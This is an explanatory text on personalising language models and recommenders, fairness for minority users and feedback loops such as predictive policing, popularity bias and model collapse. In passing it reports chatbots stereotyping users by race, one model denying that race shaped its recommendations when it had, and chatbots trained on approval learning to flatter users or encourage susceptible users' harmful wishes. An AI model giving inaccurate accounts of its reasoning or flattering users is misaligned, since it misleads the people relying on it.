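Personalisation could spare minorities much of what they lose when a developer trains one model for everybody. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a shared model always fits the minority's preferences worse than the majority's, and that the minority's fit gets worse as the majority's share grows. But a personalised system needs data about each user, and where it has little, it may infer that user's preferences from their group.

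### Notes, vectors and separate models

The simplest way to personalise a model's responses is to put text about the user in the prompt. A chatbot can store a note such as "uses a wheelchair" and add it to later prompts, with no new training. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to write such a description from the user's past choices.

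Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a list of numbers $z$ instead of a note. In their method, *variational preference learning* (VPL), an encoder takes several comparisons $C$ made by one user and produces a probability distribution $q(z \mid C)$ over possible lists. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input, so the user's chance of preferring $y$ to $y'$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y,z)-r(x,y',z)\big)$. Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

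$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{the user's choices} \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $p(z)$ is the same for all users. The penalty keeps each user close to this common starting point unless the comparisons give a reason to move. VPL doesn't need to know anyone's race or gender, but *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out two practical limits. The developer must know which comparisons came from the same rater, and each new user must answer a fixed number of questions.

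Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards. VPL can learn much larger rewards for one user than for another, and a policy trained on both may then adapt mainly to the user with the larger rewards. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the answer to others in the data, so every user's rewards lie between 0 and 1.

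A developer can instead train a separate reward model for each user, or a small set of added weights called an *adapter*, but both need a lot of data from each person. A mixture needs less. It gives user $i$ the reward

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y),$$

where all users share the reward functions $\phi_k$ and only the weights $w_{i,k}$ are personal. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use just two shared functions. Every new user begins with the same weights, which the program adjusts in one step using that user's few comparisons. Training looks for starting weights from which this single step works well, and it gives extra importance to users whose choices the model predicts badly.

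### Gains for simulated and real users

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on two simulated users, one who always preferred the more helpful answer and one who always preferred the more honest one. They kept only pairs of answers on which the two users disagreed, so a shared reward model had to be wrong about one of them every time. The shared model predicted the users' choices with 50 per cent accuracy, and VPL with 75 per cent. With four simulated users, who agreed on some pairs, the shared model's accuracy was 53 per cent and VPL's was 61 per cent. The researchers trained personalised policies only for simulated robots, not for a chatbot.

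Gains for real people have been much smaller. Cai and colleagues used data from 1,287 PRISM participants, with about six conversations each. An ordinary reward model predicted 64.4 per cent of the participants' choices, VPL predicted 64.3 per cent, and none of the other existing personalised methods beat the ordinary model. Cai and colleagues' new method reached 65.3 per cent. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 training comparisons from each rater, it reached 69.6 per cent, against 67.8 per cent for the ordinary model.

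The simulated users make personalisation look easier than it is, because they disagree by design and never contradict themselves. Simulated users remain common in this research. For example, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates its method on three widely used benchmarks, all with constructed or simulated users. More capable models haven't solved personalisation. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of predicting individual preferences, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76 per cent in every subject area.

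An average also doesn't show who benefits. In the PRISM test, the method of Cai and colleagues correctly predicted only about 38 per cent of choices for the worst-served tenth of users, which is worse than guessing. But much of that could be chance. If the model were equally accurate for everyone, at 65 per cent, and each user supplied ten independent test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 37 per cent. Giving more weight to badly predicted users raised the 38 per cent figure by less than 1 percentage point.

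*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence from a comparison of eight methods. One of its datasets had eight simulated users, including one who agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. The shared reward model did poorly for this user, while a separate model trained only on the user's own choices did well. The method with the best average accuracy, which learns from all users but also has a vector for each one, succeeded only partly, possibly because part of its training objective does not depend on who the user is.

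### Why unusual users wait longer

A system with little data about someone usually relies on the average user instead. One simple rule gives a user's own $n$ ratings a weight of $n/(n+20)$ and the average of all users the remaining weight. Five ratings then count for 20 per cent of the prediction, and 80 ratings for 80 per cent.

In the first museum example, one person in five prefers the answer that explains where the step-free entrance is. Consider a new user who always prefers it. After five ratings, the system puts the chance that this user will prefer it at

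$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36,$$

so it still gives the short answer. The prediction passes one half only at the thirteenth rating and reaches 0.84 after 80. A user who always prefers the short answer gets it from the first day without rating anything.

Under standard assumptions, the rule has the smallest average squared error when its constant, here 20, equals the variance of one person's ratings divided by the variance between people's tastes. Even then, it can serve some users badly. Its expected error for one person is $20/(n+20)$ times that person's distance from the average, so the error is largest for the people furthest from the average. VPL's penalty and the shared starting weights of Cai and colleagues create a similar pull towards the common pattern.

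In a simulated robot task, VPL adapted equally well with half as many questions when it chose the most informative ones. Dong and colleagues found that Group Preference Optimization, a method trained to adapt from a few examples, came close to the accuracy of separate models after only 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user barely improved on the shared one. But even 30 comparisons is a lot to ask of someone with a quick question. In the PRISM test, Group Preference Optimization did no better than the ordinary model.

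A user with common tastes who switches off a chatbot's memory for privacy loses little, but a user with rare tastes goes back to getting answers suited to the majority.

### Recommendations by age and gender

Recommender systems have adapted to individuals for much longer than chatbots have, so there is more evidence about whom they serve well. Researchers often test them by hiding some items that each user liked and checking how highly the system ranks those items. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) found in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* that accuracy differed between demographic groups in two datasets. The differences matched group size only in some cases, so a shortage of data can't fully explain them.

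*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026), which studies how an attacker could make recommendations less fair, found that women still got worse recommendations than men even before any attack. The data that researchers use are also unbalanced. According to Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), about 31 per cent of users in a standard music dataset are women and 8 per cent are under 18, compared with 28 and 4 per cent in a standard film dataset.

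A small group doesn't always get poor recommendations. *Are Recommender Systems Serving Children?* (Ungruh, 2025) reports that children in the music dataset generally got recommendations that suited their tastes, even though those tastes differed from the adult mainstream's. Training systems on children's data alone gave inconsistent results. A model trained only on a minority's data avoids the majority's influence, but it also misses any patterns in the majority's data that would have improved its recommendations.

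Demographic parity is a poor test of fairness in personalisation. One version requires the same average predicted rating for every group, which *Beyond Parity* (2017) argues can damage recommendations when tastes differ between groups. Comparing accuracy across groups is better but can miss other problems. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that a system can be equally accurate for two groups and still recommend different items to them in ways that reinforce stereotypes. A system can also look fair by gender and by age separately but serve, say, older women badly.

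### Guessing a person's tastes from a group

To help new users sooner, a developer could start with the average preferences of each user's group instead of the average for everyone. Suppose 60 per cent of users over 70 want step-by-step instructions, compared with 30 per cent of all users. If everybody gets short instructions, 40 per cent of the older users get what they want. A default based on age raises this to 60 per cent, but the other 40 per cent are now given instructions they don't want, because of their age.

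Weeber and colleagues cite research in which adapting answers to a user's demographic group made the answers more helpful, so guessing the group can benefit users. It is also stereotyping, because the system then infers the person's tastes from the group.

Chatbots do this without being programmed to. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models, asking them to recommend universities or neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only hinted at it, through dialect or a detail such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers then used official statistics to find what share of the people in each recommended place were of the user's race.

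Stating a race other than white changed the recommendations most. Hints such as the volunteering also consistently shifted them towards places with more people of the implied race. Dialect had little effect on which places were recommended, but it did affect the reasons given. Among students who described the same grades and worries about cost, those who wrote in a Hispanic dialect were told more about lenient admissions, and those who wrote in a Black dialect were told more about part-time work.

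The researchers also asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had suggested were on average 17.1 per cent Black, compared with 12.5 per cent when the request contained no clue to race. But for GPT-4o mini's university recommendations, the two figures were almost identical. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a chatbot's explanation of its recommendations.

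Ignoring race would not have made the service equal, because the default recommendations already suited white users. They got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while others had to say more about themselves to get a similar fit. Saying more didn't guarantee good recommendations, though. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested contained only 7.8 per cent of the cities' Black population, compared with more than half for Gemini 1.5 Pro's suggestions.

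One way to tell wanted adaptation from stereotyping is to ask whether the user expressed the preference itself. A student who asks for historically Black universities has expressed one. A student who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" has asked the chatbot to consider race but hasn't said how, so a mixed list or a clarifying question would be safer than a list of only historically Black universities. A student who mentions volunteering hasn't asked the chatbot to consider race, and may not be Black.

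It also matters whether users can see and correct what a system infers about them. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that users should know when a system has inferred their identity and should control how it uses that inference. They criticise ChatGPT's memory because it was on by default and users had to search through it to find out what it had saved. Still, a written note is much easier to correct than VPL's list of numbers, which the user can't interpret. A developer who uses such a list could offer a few plain settings that override it, such as a choice of more or less detail.

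### Limits and autonomy

A system may need to decline to serve some preferences, even ones a user has clearly revealed. Dong and colleagues took a reward model trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. With the two datasets of simulated users who disagreed strongly, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 per cent, a loss they call a "personalisation tax". The loss hardly appeared with the Reddit summaries, where real raters mostly agreed and there was little to personalise. They also warn of filter bubbles and political polarisation. Citing work by Kirk on the bounds of personalisation, they call balancing its benefits and risks the central challenge.

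People other than the user also have interests, like the deaf waiter in the manager's letter. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes a case where many users together cause harm. An assistant that helps one harsh reviewer write consistently harsh reviews may do little damage, but if it does the same for every harsh reviewer, authors may stop submitting papers to the conference.

Defenders of personalisation reply that somebody always decides how a chatbot behaves, and at present a fairly small group of researchers and companies does. Dong and colleagues see personalisation as a way to share that power with users. The course text likewise treats autonomy as paramount in low-stakes matters such as shopping. On this view, developers should forbid an adaptation only if they can show that it does harm, not because they dislike the user's taste.

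This reply is convincing for tone, length and detail, where a bad choice does the user little harm and is easy to reverse. It is weaker for children, whose tastes may not match what is suitable for their age. *When Preference Is Not Enough* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2026) checked whether recommendations suited children's maturity and found that standard tests miss unsuitable ones, because those tests mainly reward a match with past choices.

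Developers can often set limits and still respect users' autonomy. For example, they could apply one safety and accuracy test to every answer, then use the user's own reward to choose among those that pass. The 20 per cent loss is therefore better evidence against training on individual choices alone than against personalisation in general. Respect for autonomy does not justify guessing users' preferences from their dialect or hobbies, because the users never made the choices attributed to them.

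## Feedback loops between a system and its users

Recommenders and chatbots learn people's tastes partly from choices that the systems' earlier outputs helped to produce. A listener who is offered only football podcasts can't show an interest in gardening ones. Depending on what the output changes, such a loop can turn a small difference between groups into a large one, or it can correct an error.

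### Five kinds of loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five loops in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. The last column uses Suresh and Guttag's names for the biases.

| Loop | What the output changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | A speech recogniser misunderstands non-native speakers, who stop using it | Representation |
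| Individual | The person | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinions | Historical |
| Feature | What the system records about the person | A borrower repays a loan, and their credit score rises | Measurement |
| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely | Measurement |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them | Representation, evaluation |

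The individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. If a college publishes its admission rule, some applicants will study harder and become better prepared, while others will take coaching that raises only their test scores. The college sees the same higher scores in both cases.

One decision can start several feedback loops at once. To separate their effects, Pagan and colleagues simulated each one on a platform with 1,000 users in two groups. For the sampling loop, they assumed that users left if the platform didn't recommend an item to them, and that newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was already larger. The group less interested in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. For the feature loop, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest, but the users' later clicks corrected the error. These results follow from the assumptions, but they show that a feedback loop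 isn't inherently harmful.

### How a small lead grows

A simple model shows when a loop enlarges a group's lead. Let $s$ be the group's share of this round's training data, and let its share of the next round's data be

$$s' = \frac{s^k}{s^k+(1-s)^k}.$$

The number $k$ measures how strongly a group's lead in one round's data affects the next round's. At $k=1$ the response is proportional, so the share stays the same. The value could exceed 1 if the system improves most for the larger group, whose members then use it more, and could fall below 1 if the developer recruits extra people from the smaller group. Each round raises the odds $s/(1-s)$ to the power $k$, so $t$ rounds raise the original odds to the power $k^t$. The table starts from a share of 55 per cent.

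| $k$ | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 54.0% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1.2 | 56.0% | 62.2% | 77.6% | Over 99.9% |

A developer could easily miss the start of this process. At $k=1.2$, the first round shifts the share by only one percentage point, and the standard error of the share in a sample of 10,000 users is half a point. In a real system, $k$ would also change from round to round.

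### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Research on predictive policing contains the clearest proof of a runaway feedback loop. Police discover crimes where they patrol, much as a recommender collects clicks only on the items it shows.

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied an algorithm from the company PredPol, which predicts crime from the type, place and time of past crimes, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Health surveys suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city, but some mainly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would uncover 20 per cent more crime, the predictions for the patrolled areas rose further and further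 above those for the rest of the city.

The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use predictions that any police force had received. Critics also objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that drug crime has the advantage that the health surveys measure it independently. She adds that the feedback loop would make the data unrepresentative even if they were representative at first.

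Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove why this happens. They imagine an urn that holds one ball for each recorded crime, labelled with its area, A or B. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, patrols the area on the label and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball with that label goes into the urn. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls in the urn, and chances $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ of finding a crime on a patrol, the next new ball belongs to A with probability

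$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}.$$

In an urn model of predictive policing, each area's share of the balls sets its chance of being patrolled, and each crime that a patrol finds adds a ball for that area. An area therefore gains balls faster if it has more crime or if it already has more balls. Suppose a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11 per cent chance in area B. If patrols were allocated in proportion to crime, B would get 52 per cent of them, but in the urn model B's share eventually approaches 100 per cent. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split settles at a random level that depends on the early records.

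The correction is to discard some of the discoveries. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the police drop 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. With $n = n_A + n_B$, the chances of adding a ball for A and for B become

$$\frac{n_A}{n}\,\lambda_A\,\frac{n_B}{n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n_B}{n}\,\lambda_B\,\frac{n_A}{n}.$$

The numbers of balls now affect both chances equally, so the new balls reflect only the crime rates. In simulations with the Oakland data, PredPol's predictions swung widely from run to run, but with the correction they varied around the right values.

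Residents' crime reports do not depend on where police patrol, so they weaken the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends about 54 per cent of patrols to B, close to the correct 52 per cent. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. If residents of one neighbourhood distrust the police and rarely call them, the correction may not work.

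The field evidence is more reassuring, though narrower in scope. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of target areas from either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's target areas, but those areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower.

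The trial used reports of burglary and car crime, which depend less on patrols than drug arrests do. It compared the algorithm with analysts, whose maps may also have been biased. The two methods alternated in the same divisions, so the trial could not show how the records would have developed under the algorithm alone. Brantingham and Mohler had co-written the paper that presented the algorithm.

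### Popularity and sameness in recommendations

The urn model also applies to a simple recommender. Suppose a music site chooses between two songs in proportion to their past clicks, and listeners like both equally. If each song starts with one click, the first song's long-run share of clicks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If it starts with nine clicks and the other with one, its expected share stays at 90 per cent. Through this *popularity bias*, musicians from a small community could remain obscure because their first audience was small, while the site's click data made it look as if listeners preferred other music.

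*Homogenisation* is a related effect in which users' behaviour becomes more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulates recommenders trained on data shaped by earlier recommendations. The simulated recommenders made users' choices more similar without making the recommendations more useful.

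Evidence from live systems is harder to find. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies of bias in recommenders tested their methods without updating the model, so those tests could not detect a feedback loop. In their own review, the studies that ran live tests mostly measured performance, such as clicks, rather than fairness.

Audits can show what a deployed ranking system selects. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking showed users more emotional posts and more posts hostile to their political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking by users' stated preferences reduced the hostile content but may have strengthened echo chambers. The audit shows that engagement is a poor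 measure of what users want, but it did not follow the system through repeated training, so it can't show how much of the effect came from a feedback loop.

### Users who leave

A group that gets bad service may stop using a system, and its absence then makes the service worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write the expected number of users from group $g$ in the next round as

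$$n_g' = n_g\,\nu(R_g) + b_g,$$

where $R_g$ is the group's average loss, $\nu(R_g)$ is the share of users who stay and $b_g$ is the number of newcomers.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups join in every round, and the share of each group that leaves equals its error rate. With error rates of 10 and 40 per cent, the groups settle at 1,000 and 250 users, because at those sizes 100 people leave each group per round. The second group makes up half of the newcomers but only a fifth of the users. If the developer retrains on data from this mix of users and the error rates become 8 and 50 per cent, the groups move towards 1,250 and 200 users, and the second group's share falls towards 14 per cent.

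A system that starts out fair may not stay fair. In one simulation, two equally large groups began with similar accuracy, but chance gave one group slightly more data. Training on the average user then favoured that group, and after 500 rounds the other group had almost disappeared.

To prevent this, Hashimoto and colleagues use *distributionally robust optimisation*, which concentrates on the users with the highest losses. For a chosen threshold $\eta$, training minimises the average of

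$$\big(\max\{\ell-\eta,\,0\}\big)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. With $\eta=1$, a loss of 0.5 counts as nothing, a loss of 2 counts as 1, and a loss of 4 counts as 9. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's group. With a suitable threshold, the method puts an upper limit on the average loss of every group above a chosen minimum size, though the limit can be loose.

The researchers tested this on software that suggests the next word, using 366,361 tweets in African American English and in the English typical of white Americans. They assigned 1,000 online workers to different versions of the software and had them copy out tweets in one of the two dialects. They then used the workers' answers to simulate how the groups would change over time. For the smaller dialect group, the method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to keep using the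 software from 70 to 85 per cent. The other group's results fell slightly. The workers did not have to speak the dialect they copied, and the researchers did not observe whether they would actually have kept using the software.

Loss can be high even when the system is not failing anyone, because careless clicks are hard to predict and an attacker could supply strange data that look like the preferences of a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans, because the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

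### Fair decisions that do harm later

A system that meets a definition of fairness can still leave a group worse off later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) prove this for loans in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They measure the average change in a group's credit scores after one round of lending.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100. Of 100 people in a disadvantaged group, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 have a 70 per cent chance, and 50 have a 50 per cent chance. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will lend only to the first 20, and the group's average score rises by 7 points. If a demographic parity rule requires the bank to lend to half the group, the next 30 people gain 5 points each on average, and the group's average rises by 8.5. If the rule requires the bank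 to lend to 90 per cent, another 40 people lose 25 points each on average, and the group's average ends up 1.5 points below where it started.

This harm is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then gives up less profit by making bad loans to that group than by refusing good ones to everyone else. Equal opportunity can also do harm, by requiring either too many loans or fewer than the bank would have chosen to make. Neither rule is always better than the other.

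Fairness rules may still be justified, because the model covers only a single round and assumes that a refusal has no effect on a person's score. Liu and colleagues also show that if a bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, the rules help in a wider range of cases. They suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank raises the group's scores as much as it can within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a similar method, which trains classifiers under constraints on their later effects. Both approaches need a good forecast of how a decision will affect people, which is often the hardest thing to obtain.

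Recommenders face a similar risk. Liu and colleagues note that people who see an advertisement that doesn't interest them may become less interested in the product. A site that met a quota by showing women unsuitable job advertisements could discourage them from clicking on suitable ones, and the log would record this as a lack of interest.

### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative prediction* is prediction that changes what it predicts. Suppose a group's default rate is 8 per cent plus one fifth of the rate the lender predicts, because a higher prediction brings higher interest. If the lender first predicts 8 per cent, 9.6 per cent default. The next prediction is 9.6 per cent, and the default rate becomes 9.92 per cent. Retraining settles at

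$$\frac{8\%}{1-0.2}=10\%.$$

Pagan and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the outcomes that follow its deployment leaves it unchanged. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) prove in *Performative Prediction* that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss has a suitable shape and people's behaviour does not respond too strongly to the model.

A stable prediction can still be unfair. Suppose a second group also has a basic default rate of 8 per cent, but the lender raises this group's interest more steeply, which adds half of the predicted rate to the basic rate instead of a fifth. The group's default rate settles at 16 per cent. The lender's predictions are exactly right for both groups and satisfy calibration, although its own prices caused the entire gap. The lender could discover this only through an experiment with prices or a good causal model.

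### Loops in language models

Chatbots learn from users' reactions much as recommenders do. In a simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot went through repeated cycles of conversation and training and learned to encourage the harmful wishes of susceptible users. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users shows that a reward based on approval can also go wrong with real users, though OpenAI withdrew the update before many cycles could follow.

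Meta's chatbot characters went through many rounds of retraining on user data. Nie and colleagues set quotas for each sample, which stop the most popular characters from dominating the data. But if members of a group have already stopped using the chatbots, a sample that matches the remaining traffic will leave them out too, and the published averages would not show that they had left.

A second loop arises because later models train on text that earlier models wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that rare kinds of content disappear when models train on such text indiscriminately. Chance alone can cause such losses. If a model uses a dialect phrase in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 of its documents has a 37 per cent chance of not containing the phrase. If the phrase is missing, a new model trained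 only on that sample cannot learn it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that developers can avoid the collapse by adding the generated text to the original data instead of replacing the original data.

Bias can grow even without such accidents of sampling. *Bias Amplification: Large Language Models as Increasingly Biased Media* (2024) reports that the old model GPT-2 leaned further to the political right each time the researchers trained it on its own output. Preference training can have a similar effect. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reference model gives both equally often, and $\beta=0.5$. The optimal policy then gives A 69 per cent of the time. If the developer treats the chatbot's answers as evidence of what people prefer and repeats the training from the same reference model, A's share rises to 84 per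 cent and then to 96 per cent. This is the share model above with $k=1/\beta=2$.

People may also adopt opinions from a chatbot and repeat them in text that trains its successor. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this could fix existing beliefs in place, including false ones. They produced the effect in simulations and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of real conversations after new GPT versions came out. The drops are consistent with lock-in, but changes in who used the chatbot, or what they used it for, could also have contributed. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare them with people who did not use the new version.

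### Exploration, outside data and monitoring

*Exploration* means sometimes choosing an output that the system does not currently rate highest, to learn about it. In Pagan and colleagues' simulation of the model loop, the recommender soon predicted one group's interests well but took much longer with the other group, to which it rarely showed the item. Its predictions for that group improved only because noise in the data occasionally led it to recommend the item anyway. Deliberate exploration would have produced those recommendations sooner, but users wouldn't have wanted some of them.

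Exploration alone may not remove the distortion. In the policing example, suppose the police choose the area for one patrol in ten by coin toss. The area with slightly more crime then receives about 68 per cent of patrols, far better than 100 but still well above the correct 52. The police also need to correct for where they looked, either by discarding discoveries, as Ensign and colleagues do, or by weighting each discovery in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol there. As with clicks, the weights become unreliable for places the police rarely visit.

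Outside data weaken the feedback loop because they do not pass through it. In the example with answers A and B, suppose half of each round's data come from new human raters, of whom 60 per cent still prefer A. The chatbot's use of A then settles at 90 per cent instead of approaching 100. If four fifths of the data come from such raters, it settles at 74 per cent, close to the 69 per cent that a single round of training produces. The gap between 69 and 60 per cent comes from the weak penalty, so more data would not remove it. The raters must be people whose views the chatbot has not already changed, and such people may become harder to find as more people use chatbots.

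Developers should monitor each group over time, including people who leave. Suppose 600 of 1,000 older users are satisfied and the other 400 leave. A survey of the remaining users would show that satisfaction had risen from 60 to 100 per cent, but developers who followed all 1,000 would see that nobody's service had improved. Trials of new versions should also last long enough for people to decide whether to stay. Meta's trials typically lasted a week, which may be too short to detect a slow loss of users from one group.

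### What European law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The article does not name a method or limit how large a gap between groups may grow.

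The rule does not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

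The rule will not cover many chatbots and recommenders because their uses are not high-risk. It may also be unclear when a system "continues to learn". A model that updates itself from each user's reactions plainly does, but a developer might argue that a model retrained in-house and released as a new version does not, even though the same feedback loop can occur in both cases. Nolte, Rateike and Finck identify legal difficulties and shortcomings in Article 15 more generally in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

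The July 2026 amendment also makes monitoring by group easier. Developers often lack data on traits such as ethnicity or disability, and European law strictly protects such data. A new Article 4a lets developers process it, subject to safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. For systems that are not high-risk, the article specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs, but it does not oblige anyone to look for bias in these systems.
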